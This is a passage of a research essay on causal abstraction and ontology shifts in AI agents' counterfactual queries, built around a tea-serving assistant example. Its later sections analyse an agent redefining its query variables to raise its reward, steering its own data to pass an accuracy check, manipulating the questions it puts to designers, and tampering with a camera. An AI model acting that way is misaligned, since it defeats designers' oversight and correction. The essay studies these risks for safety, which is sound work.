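Researchers in causal abstraction study when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues give an exact test. Let τ be the abstraction map, and let ω be a function that translates each intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model passes if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(Pr_detailed under do(i)) = Pr_coarse under do(ω(i))

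*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes two procedures that must give the same probabilities. In the first, a modeller intervenes in the detailed model, works out the results and translates them into coarse terms. In the second, the modeller translates the intervention first and then performs it in the coarse model.

Useful coarse models can pass this test. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 people voting on a proposal, divided into three groups, such as older wealthy voters and young single people. A campaign can run two advertisements, which equally affect the chance that each person within a group votes for the proposal. A model that records only each group's total and the winner then predicts the effect of the advertisements correctly. It passes because the modeller may change only the advertisements. An intervention on one person's vote would have no clear translation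 into group totals.

The old tea model fails because it represents three different interventions as do(P=1) and predicts acceptance with probability 0.8 for all of them. The detailed model predicts 0.5 when the intervention gives the human a craving but no favourable judgement. For the other two ways of setting P to 1, it predicts 0.9 and 0.7, so the old model is off by 0.1 in each case. Adjusting the old figure can't fix this, since no single figure can match all three predictions.

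The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the only one is "do nothing", the old model passes, because it reproduces what the assistant has observed. Beckers and Halpern criticise the definition for being this lenient, since with few interventions and suitably chosen probabilities, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. Their stricter definition requires the relation between the models to hold for any probabilities. It also derives the translation of interventions from the abstraction map, so a modeller can't choose freely which interventions correspond.

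A modeller can still shorten the list, and the choice of list then determines what the query means. If the only way it allows of making P equal 1 is to set both craving and judgement to 1, the condition requires do(P=1) to give 0.9. If it allows only a craving without a favourable judgement, the condition requires 0.5.

### What approximate versions allow

Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that later work might require only approximate equality, since a small, slightly inaccurate model can be more useful than a large, accurate one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) developed this idea, and more recent papers measure the error in various ways. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) compares the two models' predictions across interventions and environments and combines the mismatches into a single error. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*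 (2026) also derives its error measure from the consistency condition, and notes that several detailed interventions may correspond to the same coarse one.

For the old tea model, the mismatches are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average, weighted by past shares, is 0.14, and the largest is 0.3. Changing the old figure from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce the largest mismatch to 0.2, but no figure could reduce it further, because the true answers range from 0.5 to 0.9.

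An error matters only if it changes what the agent does, and an error that is small on average can still do that. Here the average error is 0.14, which might be acceptable for many purposes, but the assistant would still serve tea to someone with only a craving, whose chance of accepting is below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.4, all three interventions would lead to the same action and the split would be harmless.

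Another approach keeps exact agreement but changes what a coarse intervention means. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) treats setting a coarse variable as a random draw from the corresponding detailed values, weighted by their probabilities in the original distribution. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, develop a general method of this kind, called projected abstraction. It covers cases where detailed values that share a coarse value have different downstream effects, which most earlier definitions rule out.

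Xia and Bareinboim's running example has two insurance companies. Two of the available plans are cheap, and claims are approved with probability 0.9 on the good one and 0.1 on the bad one. At the more reputable company, a cheap plan is the good one 80% of the time, so setting a customer's plan to "cheap" gives a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of approval. At the other company, the proportions are reversed and the chance is 0.26. They prove that a coarse model built this way agrees with the detailed model on every query that can be stated in coarse terms, including counterfactuals about particular cases, which Rubenstein and colleagues did not cover.

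The coarse model may need extra arrows, however. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model doesn't distinguish between the cheap plans, but the company still affects which one a customer is likely to have, so the diagram needs a direct arrow from company to approval. This matters for the safety designs that use a missing arrow to show that an agent has no incentive to influence something. If the tea assistant's behaviour affects the mix of craving and judgement, the repaired coarse model needs a direct arrow from that behaviour to acceptance. Setting P to 1 then no longer blocks the assistant's influence, and any proof that relied on the arrow's absence would fail.

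### Averaging by past frequency

For the tea query, the random draw gives the old answer of 0.8. This is attractive because learning a better model doesn't by itself change what the assistant does. The answer also stays the same if the new variables split again, because the probabilities of the smaller categories, weighted by their shares, still give the same average.

A more general version of this rule addresses the gap between people's concepts and physics. Someone who wonders how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain changes a "weather" variable in their mental model and imagines the rest. If a physicist tried to make this question precise by replacing part of the sky with a rain cloud and running the laws of physics forward, the picnickers would see a cloud appear from nowhere, which is not what the person had in mind.

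The proposed solution starts with a probability distribution over mental states for each possible state of the world. Bayes' rule combines this with prior probabilities for the states of the world to give the reverse distribution, which is over states of the world for each mental state. To answer the query, one applies the do operator to the mental variable, then uses the reverse distribution to look up the states of the world that go with the new mental state. In the tea example, P serves as the mental variable, and the reverse distribution assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three states where P=1. For real human concepts, the hard part is getting the first distribution, which probably depends on many accidents of how human brains evolved and learned.

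Past frequencies can also be a poor guide to what would happen under an intervention. In Pearl's example, diners who had a terrible meal say they should have asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the bad restaurant and 10% to each of the others. Going by these frequencies, the diners would have been equally likely to end up at either alternative.

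But suppose that the third restaurant pays 10% of drivers to take everyone there. The other 90% never go there, and take eight in nine of their passengers to the first restaurant and the rest to the second. The overall frequencies are the same as before, but if passengers ruled out the first restaurant, all the independent drivers would go to the second, and the odds would be 9 to 1 in favor of the second over the third. Pearl presents this as a debate. One side defends equal odds as the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the types of driver. The other calls the assumption that proportions stay the same "utterly ad hoc" and says that without more information the answer is a range.

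The tea assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose the human gave up tea last month on a doctor's advice. If they wanted tea today, it would probably be a craving that went against their judgement, and the relevant figure would be 0.5. The average over past afternoons is still 0.8, so the assistant would offer the tea. It could correct the mistake by conditioning on the doctor's advice, as Xia and Bareinboim condition on the insurance company, but only if its model includes the advice and it can estimate the advice's effect. Reporting the range from 0.5 to 0.9 would be safer, but the range includes the threshold, so the assistant would need another way to decide, such as asking the human.

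The difficulty remains if we change the weights. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, also use a weighted average over the ways of making an "or" true, and any such average needs a source for its weights. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses a maximum-entropy distribution, which makes all detailed states with the same coarse value equally likely when there are finitely many of them. For the tea query, this gives (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.7, and changes in the human's past habits would not affect the weights.

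But equal weights depend on how the model divides up the possibilities. Suppose the assistant later splits judgement into an opinion about health and an opinion about the time of day, either of which is enough for J=1. There are now three ways to have a favourable judgement, and seven states in which P=1. Weighting these seven states equally raises the answer to about 0.76, although the human is no more likely to accept tea in any of the original situations.

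### Taking the smallest change

Another rule is to choose the intervention that changes the least. Machine-learning researchers often use it to explain automated decisions, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant what small change would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes an ideal explanation as one that alters values as little as possible, but adds that several different explanations are often more informative than one.

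Suppose the human currently has neither a craving nor a favourable judgement. Changing either one is enough to make P=1, so the rule excludes changing both, even though both were present on 70% of the afternoons when the human wanted tea. Changing only the craving is then tied with changing only the judgement. Breaking the tie by past frequency gives craving twice the weight of judgement, and the answer is (2 × 0.5 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.57, so the assistant doesn't serve tea. If the two have equal weight, the answer is exactly 0.6 and the assistant serves tea.

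Pearl's version of the rule treats two possible worlds as equally similar to the real one if they share the same history up to the intervention, and divides the probability among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. Worlds where both variables change are therefore no longer at a disadvantage, and if the model has no earlier variables, the answer is again 0.8.

Choosing between these versions means choosing how to measure distance. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that selecting different possible worlds can change whether a counterfactual is true. If the assistant's model represented judgement as ten separate opinions that all had to change together, a rule that counted changes would always prefer creating a craving, and the answer would be 0.5, even though nothing about the human would be different. Armstrong's closest-world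 reading also depends on the ontology, but here the rule is supposed to resolve a problem that a change of ontology caused.

A small change can also produce a strange world. The smallest change that makes a losing candidate win an election might be to alter the final count. Officials would then find that the total didn't match the ballots, and they might investigate. Someone asking how the candidate would have governed probably means a world where more people voted for the candidate, which requires many more changes.

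### Letting the designer specify

An agent left to choose might pick the version it likes, so the designers could specify which one they mean. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* (2026) makes a related recommendation for machine learning, arguing that many counterfactual explanations are under-specified rather than false. They may omit which alternatives are relevant, hold some features fixed even though changing others would affect them, or recommend changes without accounting for the person and institution involved. For example, telling someone that they would have got a loan with a higher income leaves open whether they change jobs, and whether the bank will still use the same rule when they reapply.

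As a remedy, the paper proposes a "counterfactual contract" that states these assumptions explicitly. For the tea query, the contract would have to specify which of the three states the designers mean, whether a change in craving may affect judgement, and whether the human's way of deciding stays the same. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) supports the need for an explicit choice, as it sets out axioms for different kinds of counterfactual explanation and concludes that no single definition covers them all.

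If the designers care about considered judgement and specify J=1 with C=0, the answer is 0.7 and the assistant serves tea. This choice avoids giving weight to cravings the human doesn't endorse, but there may be little evidence for the estimate. Suppose the assistant has seen 200 afternoons when the human wanted tea, and only 20 involved judgement alone. An estimate of 0.7 from 20 cases has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true figure could easily be below the threshold.

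A bigger problem is that the designers wrote the original query before the assistant had variables for craving and judgement, so they could not have mentioned those variables in it. Someone has to notice the split, understand the new variables and amend the query, and may have to do so repeatedly. Features inside neural networks can also split as researchers examine them in finer detail.

Suppose judgement later splits into thinking tea would be healthy and thinking it would be polite to join a guest. Of the afternoons with judgement alone, 20% involve only the health reason, with a 0.5 chance of acceptance, and 80% involve only politeness, with a 0.75 chance. The weighted average is 0.7, so the earlier figure was correct. But the designers' instruction to set J to 1 is now ambiguous in the same way as the original query, and the possible answers again fall on both sides of 0.6.

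*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that we need an interpretation of actions as interventions to avoid an infinite regress. A designer could therefore try to specify which real action counts as setting the variable, instead of defining it through an ever more detailed model. Rubenstein and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a light bulb, which someone can stop from shining by flipping the switch or by removing the bulb.

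Even without a split, fixing a variable's value may not fully specify an intervention. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) describes three interventions that set the water in a bathtub to the same depth but have different effects on its pressure and outflow, because each replaces a different equation. It proposes that the do notation name the equation as well as the value.

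For the tea query, the designers might specify that a friend explains the benefits of tea to the human. This rules out many unintended ways of setting P to 1. But the friend might fail to persuade the human, or might create a craving as well as a favourable judgement. The assistant could then report the effect of the explanation, which may differ from the effect of wanting tea.

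## What happens to a query when its variable has no counterpart in the new model

### A preference that forms when someone asks

When P split into craving and judgement, every state of the new model still had a value of P. In some new models, states have no such value. Suppose the tea assistant learns that its human has no preference between tea and coffee until someone offers a choice. The human chooses tea 75% of the time if the person offering names it first, and 35% of the time if they name it second. The new model has variables for the order of the options and for the reply, but no variable that represents wanting tea before the offer.

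The assistant can't evaluate do(P=1) in this model, because the model has no equation for P that the intervention could replace. It also can't answer a simpler query, such as what the human preferred before anyone spoke. Imagining that the assistant had stayed switched off doesn't help either, because if nobody had offered a drink, the human would not have formed a preference.

The assistant's records show how often the human chooses tea, but that rate depends on the habits of whoever makes the offer, so it can't be a fact about what the human wanted beforehand. The human chooses tea 75% of the time when it is named first and 35% of the time when it is named second. If the two orders are equally common, the overall rate is 55%, which the old model would have taken as how often the human wanted tea. But if people name tea first nine times out of ten, the rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 35% = 71%,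 and if they name it second nine times out of ten, it is 39%.

The percentages alone don't prove that the human had no preference. They would be the same if the human wanted tea on 35% of occasions, wanted coffee on 25%, and took whatever came first on the other 40%. Nobody can make the same offer on the same afternoon in both orders, so the replies can't show which account is right. The assistant would need other evidence, such as a finding that nothing about the human before the offer helps predict the reply once the order is known.

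The definitions in the forum post *model splintering formalism* help separate this failure from splitting. A feature of a model can have no value in some cases, as with "the height of white light". A reward function carries over to a new model through what is in effect an abstraction map, which gives each new situation the reward of the corresponding old one. For the tea query, someone would first have to decide which situations in the new model count as wanting tea before the offer, and there may be none.

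### De Blanc's translation between ontologies

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. Both are finite state models. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The two models have the same actions and possible readings.

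The method is to find a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. Since the labels on states are arbitrary, φ should depend only on the structure of the models. It should match the states exactly when the two structures are identical, and almost exactly when they are nearly identical.

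To do this, de Blanc adds a second function from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict the result of an action in O₁ by translating its present state into O₀, applying the old model's transition probabilities and translating the result back. This prediction should be close to the one it gets directly from O₁. The same should hold with the models swapped, and a state and its translation should lead to similar sensor readings.

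The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), which is zero when the distribution q equals p and grows as q becomes a worse approximation to p. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The quantity to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match.)

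In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end, or just conceivably stop one square short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

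De Blanc searched for the two functions by hill-climbing, which makes small improvements from a random start, and kept the best result of ten runs. In that result, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one. The new second square maps to the old second, the new fourth maps to the old third, and the new middle square maps to each of those two old squares with a probability of about a half. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as de Blanc hoped.

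De Blanc also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery of the middle square, which comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and as one of its neighbours with probability about 0.72. The error does no harm here because all three squares have utility 0, but it could matter for a goal or query about the middle of the corridor.

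The method also cannot mark a state as having no counterpart, because φ must assign every new state to some mixture of old ones. In a small version of the tea model, the only actions are the two ways of offering drinks. In the old model, the human wants either tea or coffee before the offer and replies accordingly. The new model has only one state before the offer, and φ must give it some probability of being a state of wanting tea. If each reply translates to itself, the best fit is the average of 0.75 and 0.35, or 0.55. De Blanc's sum weights every action equally, so the best fit is still 0.55 even if people almost always name tea first.

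The minimised divergence is above zero in this case, which could serve as a warning. But it is also above zero for the corridor, where the translation is sensible, so designers would have to choose how large a divergence should trigger the warning.

### From states to interventions

To translate a counterfactual query into a new model, the agent must translate the states and find the intervention in the new model that matches the one in the query. De Blanc's method assumes such a match for the agent's own actions, since "move right" is the same action in both models, but it doesn't provide one for other interventions.

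Suppose the query is whether the agent would see the right end if someone put it on the second square from the left and it moved right twice. In the old corridor, it certainly would. In the new one, the answer depends on what "second square" meant. If it meant one step from the left end, the agent should start on the new second square, and two moves take it only to the fourth. If it meant two steps from the right end, the agent should start on the third square, and two moves take it to the end.

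The weights in φ⁻¹ carry no information about where someone would put the agent, because hill-climbing chose them to make the two models predict each other. Applying φ⁻¹ here would still give a probability of 0.27 that the agent sees the right end, since it translates the old second square into the new second square with probability 0.715 and into the new third square with probability 0.270.

The tea query is harder still because do(P=1) changes a single variable, whereas a state in de Blanc's models is a complete configuration with no separate variables. A map between states therefore doesn't specify what to change and what to hold fixed. Specifying this would require an explicit translation of interventions, such as the one in the consistency condition for causal abstraction.

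De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cite De Blanc's paper as motivation for an open problem they call ontology identification. The problem is how an agent, given goals stated in one ontology and a separate world model, can find the goals' ontology in that model.

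### The pointers problem

People and machines can also have different ontologies. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables in human world models. He represents a person as an ideal reasoner whose utility depends on the true values of the latent variables in its causal model, not on its estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out whether this is so. But if a latent variable exists only in the person's model, it is unclear what its true value would be.

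The problem is to find which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to a person's latent variables. Wentworth points out that a machine meant to help someone may predict badly if it uses that person's model, but the variables the person cares about may be undefined in a better one. He is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. This idea is related to natural latents.

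In a counterfactual query, P could therefore have been a bad match for "wanting tea" from the start. "Wanting tea" is a latent variable in the designers' model of people, while P is one in the assistant's model. The assistant might predict every reply correctly even if P differs from what the designers meant. Because both variables are latent, no experiment can confirm that they are counterparts.

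Demski's commentary on *The Pointers Problem* gives a more realistic example than tea. Many psychologists think depression is a set of conditions that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden cause. Suppose an AI models these conditions and their links but has no variable for depression. It could intervene on any of the conditions, but none of those interventions is do(depression = 0). Demski warns against an AI that responds by convincing people that depression has been cured, and against one that performs poorly because it goes back to the flawed human model.

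Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. He proposes judging the match from the human side. For example, people might come to believe that the AI's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own, much as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist. Designers could then rely on an estimate without translating the concept, but only while they still believe the latent variable exists. Once the designers of the tea assistant accept that the human has no preference before the offer, there is nothing for the assistant to estimate.

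### What to do without a counterpart

The simplest rule is for the assistant to treat the query as undefined and stop. If the assistant is making tea, this means an occasional missed cup. Stopping would do much more harm if the agent were driving a car, and an agent that stopped after every small change of model would be useless. To follow the rule, the agent must also recognise that the variable is gone, which it could not tell from the figures of 75% and 35% alone.

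The designers have to make stopping an explicit rule. Suppose they instead let undefined cases contribute nothing to the assistant's calculation, and the assistant still gives the old model a probability of 1%. The old model then determines the whole decision, and because do(P=1) gives 0.8 in that model, the assistant serves tea.

The Arbital wiki article *Ontology identification problem* describes an extreme version. An agent is supposed to make as much diamond as possible, and its utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, so when it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to the article, an agent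 that believed in quantum universes but gave them all the same utility would behave identically.

Another option is to use the nearest match in the new model. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* considers how to answer someone who asks about souls. One can explain at length why "soul" is the wrong concept, or give a plain yes or no to the question the person was getting at. The short answer works if the person's real concern is clear.

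In the tea example, the nearest match for P might be the human's reply. If the human accepts 80% of the time after saying "tea", the assistant can keep its old figure. But the designers chose P because it was supposed to come before the offer, and the reply comes after the offer and depends on how someone makes it. A disposition to choose tea in either order would come before the offer, if it exists, but the assistant can tell from the replies only that its frequency is between 10% and 35%.

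Choosing a match can also involve a value judgement. Arbital gives the example of a diamond-making agent that learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It compares this to people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. A rule that picks the nearest match makes such decisions automatically, and the designers may not notice.

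Averaging over candidates avoids picking one, but it treats them as rival hypotheses, one of which is true. If P has no counterpart, none of them is true, and more evidence won't determine the weights. In the tea example, the average ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 depending on how people made the offer, so it could fall on either side of a threshold of 0.6.

The forum post *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a conservative mixture, such as a smooth minimum, which gives most weight to the worst case. With an ordinary minimum, the assistant would put tea at 35% and coffee at 25%, coffee's share when tea comes first. Neither reaches 60%, so the assistant would serve nothing, just as if it had stopped.

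Arbital favors having the agent ask the programmers rather than average over the candidates, especially when the candidates call for different plans. Asking takes people's time after each change of model, and the agent has to know who the programmers are. Arbital gives the example of an agent that learned that "programmers were made of carbon atoms" and now finds only quantum fields. A commenter on the article doubts that this is a serious obstacle, because the agent could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics by the same process as before. That is plausible if the agent learned the concept from data, but less so if the designers wrote it by hand in terms of the old ontology.

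The designers might also have no settled answer. Demski imagines people whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, and who then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They may not trust their first reaction, and may need help to think it through. The tea designers have an easier task. They might decide that they only wanted to stop the assistant from steering the choice, and have someone else make the offer.

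If the designers form their answer when the assistant asks, they may be subject to the same order effect as the human. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that can foresee which reward function each question would lead people to endorse. By choosing the question, the AI comes close to choosing its own reward, like the child who picks which parent to ask. The post suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI could eventually use questions that pass as honest to get any answer it wanted. Asking is therefore most useful early, before the AI can arrange the answers it gets.

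### Keeping the old model for one query

The assistant could instead learn freely but keep a frozen copy of its old model just for the query. P then keeps a definite meaning and do(P=1) still gives 0.8, but nothing the assistant learns can change that figure. If the human stops liking tea and starts refusing most cups, the new model will predict the refusals, but the frozen one will still return 0.8.

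Designers could let the frozen model take in new observations, but the assistant would then score plans with one model and make them with another. Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever it serves tea to a human who wanted tea beforehand, and the frozen model treats the reply "tea" as proof of that. The new model predicts this reply 75% of the time if the assistant names tea first and 35% if it names tea second. The assistant therefore names tea first, and expects 0.75 points instead of 0.35. An assistant that also planned with the old model would see no advantage in either order, but it would lose the new model's better predictions.

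The forum post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* analyses this gap for the case where a person questions an AI whose world model differs from their own. In the intended method, the AI infers the state of the world in its own model, uses a map c to convert that into a state of the person's model, and reads off the answer. In the alternative, the AI predicts what a camera would show and works out what the person, using their own model, would infer from the video.

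The two methods agree when the camera is reliable. But if someone has hacked it to show a cat in an empty room and the AI knows this, the intended map gives "hacked camera" while the indirect method gives "cat". An agent that scores its plans by the indirect method can therefore get high scores by tampering with cameras.

A system may end up with the indirect method even if nobody chose it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The AI models individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. Translating a question about an object requires the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The length of the humans'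 rules for how objects behave grows more slowly. For large enough objects, simulating human reasoning may therefore be simpler than translating, and training that favours simple solutions could produce the simulation.

The intended map also has a drawback, because it discards whatever the human model can't express. In an example from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the AI knows about bacteria and the human knows only that Alice is sick, so the effects of the bacteria look like random noise to the human. The post expresses tentative optimism about this loss, on the grounds that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand.

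The post suggests finding the intended map by requiring it to respect changes that people can describe, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little to the left". Making the change in the AI's model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the change in the human's model. This would supply the translation of interventions that de Blanc's method lacks. It would also help to expose the indirect method, whose answer would change from "cat" to "hacked camera" if the hack were slightly different and left a visible flaw in the video. But the post offers no working version, because it is hard to learn what a described change means inside the AI's model without going through the observations again.

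## How an agent can gain by redefining the variables in its query

When a variable splits or disappears, someone has to decide what the query now means. If the agent decides, and its reward depends on the choice, it has a reason to choose the meaning that gives it the most reward. It can do this just by changing what P refers to, without pressuring the human or tampering with its reward function.

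### Choosing the reading that pays

Suppose the tea assistant earns 1 point for serving tea and 2 for serving coffee, perhaps because the designers want to use up a large stock of coffee. It must still serve tea if the answer to do(P=1) is at least 0.6, and otherwise it serves coffee. The assistant has learned the model with separate variables for craving and judgement, and must now decide which states count as P=1. This afternoon, the human has neither a craving nor a favourable judgement.

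As before, the human wants tea on half of all afternoons. On 35% of afternoons there is both a craving and a favourable judgement, on 10% only a craving, on 5% only a favourable judgement, and on 50% neither. To score a reading of P, the assistant predicts that the human will accept tea when P=1 and refuse it when P=0, and counts how often it is right.

| What P=1 means | Correct predictions | Answer to do(P=1) | Drink |
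|---|---|---|---|
| Craving or judgement | 80% | 0.8 | Tea |
| Craving | 78% | 0.5 | Coffee |
| Judgement | 80% | 0.7 | Tea |

The answer in the first row is the average over past afternoons. In the other two rows, the intervention changes one variable and leaves the other as it is today.

Reading P as craving lowers accuracy by two percentage points and doubles the assistant's payoff. The human's wants are the same as before, so the counterfactual still makes influencing them pointless, as the designers intended, but it is no longer the question the designers meant to ask.

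To put this generally, let acc(τ) be the accuracy of an abstraction map τ, q(τ) the query's answer under that map, and G(q) what the agent earns by acting on that answer. An agent that is free to choose among maps that predict about equally well will choose the τ that maximises

G(q(τ)), subject to acc(τ) ≥ best accuracy − ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the designers tolerate. For the assistant, G is 1 if q is at least 0.6 and 2 otherwise, and an ε of 0.02 is enough to let the craving map in. More detailed models generally offer more maps to choose from, and if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, some map will match a large neural network to almost any coarse model.

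People can already make this kind of choice when they explain automated decisions. *Fairwashing* (2019) considers a company that has an unfair and opaque decision system and presents a simpler model as an explanation of it. The simpler model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the original, and its unfairness is the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision. Fairwashing means finding an explanation that has high fidelity but is much less unfair than the original system. In experiments on income and criminal-justice data, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found explanations at least 50% less unfair than the original systems, with little loss of fidelity. These experiments show that there can be convenient models among those that fit nearly as well as any other. They don't show that an agent would choose such a model, because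 the researchers searched for them on purpose.

The designers of the tea assistant could rule out craving by setting ε to zero and insisting on the most accurate map, but only if the assistant's records include afternoons when the human has a favourable judgement and no craving. Craving does worse than the other readings only on those afternoons, which are one in twenty. The assistant decides when to offer tea, so it can keep them out of the records its model depends on. All three readings then predict 80.5% of the recorded replies correctly, and the assistant can choose craving without breaking the rule. More generally, if a definition depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has a reason to control what it learns.

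### Two models that no experiment can separate

Better data would expose the skipped offers, but in other cases no amount of data helps. Two versions of the original tea model gave 0.75 and 0.8 for the same past afternoon, although no experiment could tell them apart. Models like these can even give opposite answers, and *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds such cases from a small example. In it, X and U are fair coins, each 0 or 1, and nobody can see U.

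- In model A, Y = U.
- In model B, Y = X ⊕ U, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, so Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

In both models, the four combinations of X and Y are equally common. If an experimenter sets X, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true of X if the experimenter sets Y.

Now suppose X and Y both came up 0, and we ask what Y would have been if X had been 1. Pearl's first step is to infer U from the evidence, which gives U = 0 in both models. The second is to set X to 1. The third is to compute Y, which is 0 in model A and 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 in model B.

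*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes an everyday example of this from Pearl. Someone bets on a fair coin and learns only whether the bet paid. In one model, the bet pays if the guess matches the coin. In the other, it pays whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Players win half the time in both models, whatever they guess. But in the first model, a player who lost would have won with the other guess, while in the second, they would still have lost.

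If an agent's query is about Y, and the agent gets more reward when the answer is 0 than when it is 1, it can adopt model A without losing accuracy. Requiring perfect prediction would not prevent this, and neither would allowing unlimited experiments. Emadi also considers m separate pairs of X and Y, each of which may follow either model. Specifying the right one of the 2^m possible combinations takes m bits of information. Emadi proves that experiments which set variables to fixed values provide none of these bits, even if each experiment reveals the exact distribution of results. A new instrument that measured U would show which model is correct, but until then the agent can choose either one.

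The problem extends beyond this artificial example. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost all causal models, observations and experiments together leave some counterfactuals undetermined. In one of their examples, giving a drug to everyone would lower the survival rate from 40% to 25%. Their full model also implies that about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken it, a figure no trial could produce. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to abstraction maps, so a coarse model can match a detailed one on all observations and experiments and still give the wrong counterfactuals.

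### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Designers might try to detect a convenient redefinition by watching what the agent does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can learn this way. The paper assumes that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment. The second assumption is called grounding.

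In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI might have either of two models, which agree on all the training data. In both, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. For these patients, the first model gives success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, while the second gives 80% and 40%. The AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, and an observer who had watched it throughout training couldn't predict which.

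An observer can sometimes use an agent's behaviour to rule out a decision the agent might make in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible for interventions that fix known variables. Observing the agent in several environments can make the predictions more precise. If the observer and the agent know that some variable now works differently, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

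The agent's beliefs about counterfactuals are harder to infer. One such belief, which concerns fairness, is how much this person's expected outcome would change if they had belonged to another group. If outcomes are measured from 0 to 1, and m is the average outcome for people like this one in their actual group, the agent's behaviour is compatible with any belief from −m to 1 − m. That range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the agent believes its decision is unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so the observer can't conclude that the agent believes its decision is close to fair.

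Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to determine. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of a decision as the expected amount by which a person would have been better off under a default decision. Let a be the average outcome under the decision and b the average under the default, with each outcome either 0 or 1. The agent's estimate of the harm must then be between max(0, b − a) and min(b, 1 − a). (The printed theorem has a different formula, which would give a harm of 1 even if both decisions always succeeded.) In the exclusive-or example, suppose X is the decision and Y the outcome. Both averages are 0.5, so the estimate can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The harm of choosing X=1 over X=0 is 0 in model A, because X makes no difference, and 0.5 in model B.

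An agent that adopts model A because it gains more by using A will therefore pass every behavioural test of its predictions. These limits apply only to behavioural evidence, so designers who can inspect the agent's internal model, or who know something about its causal structure, may be able to learn more.

### Rigging and influence

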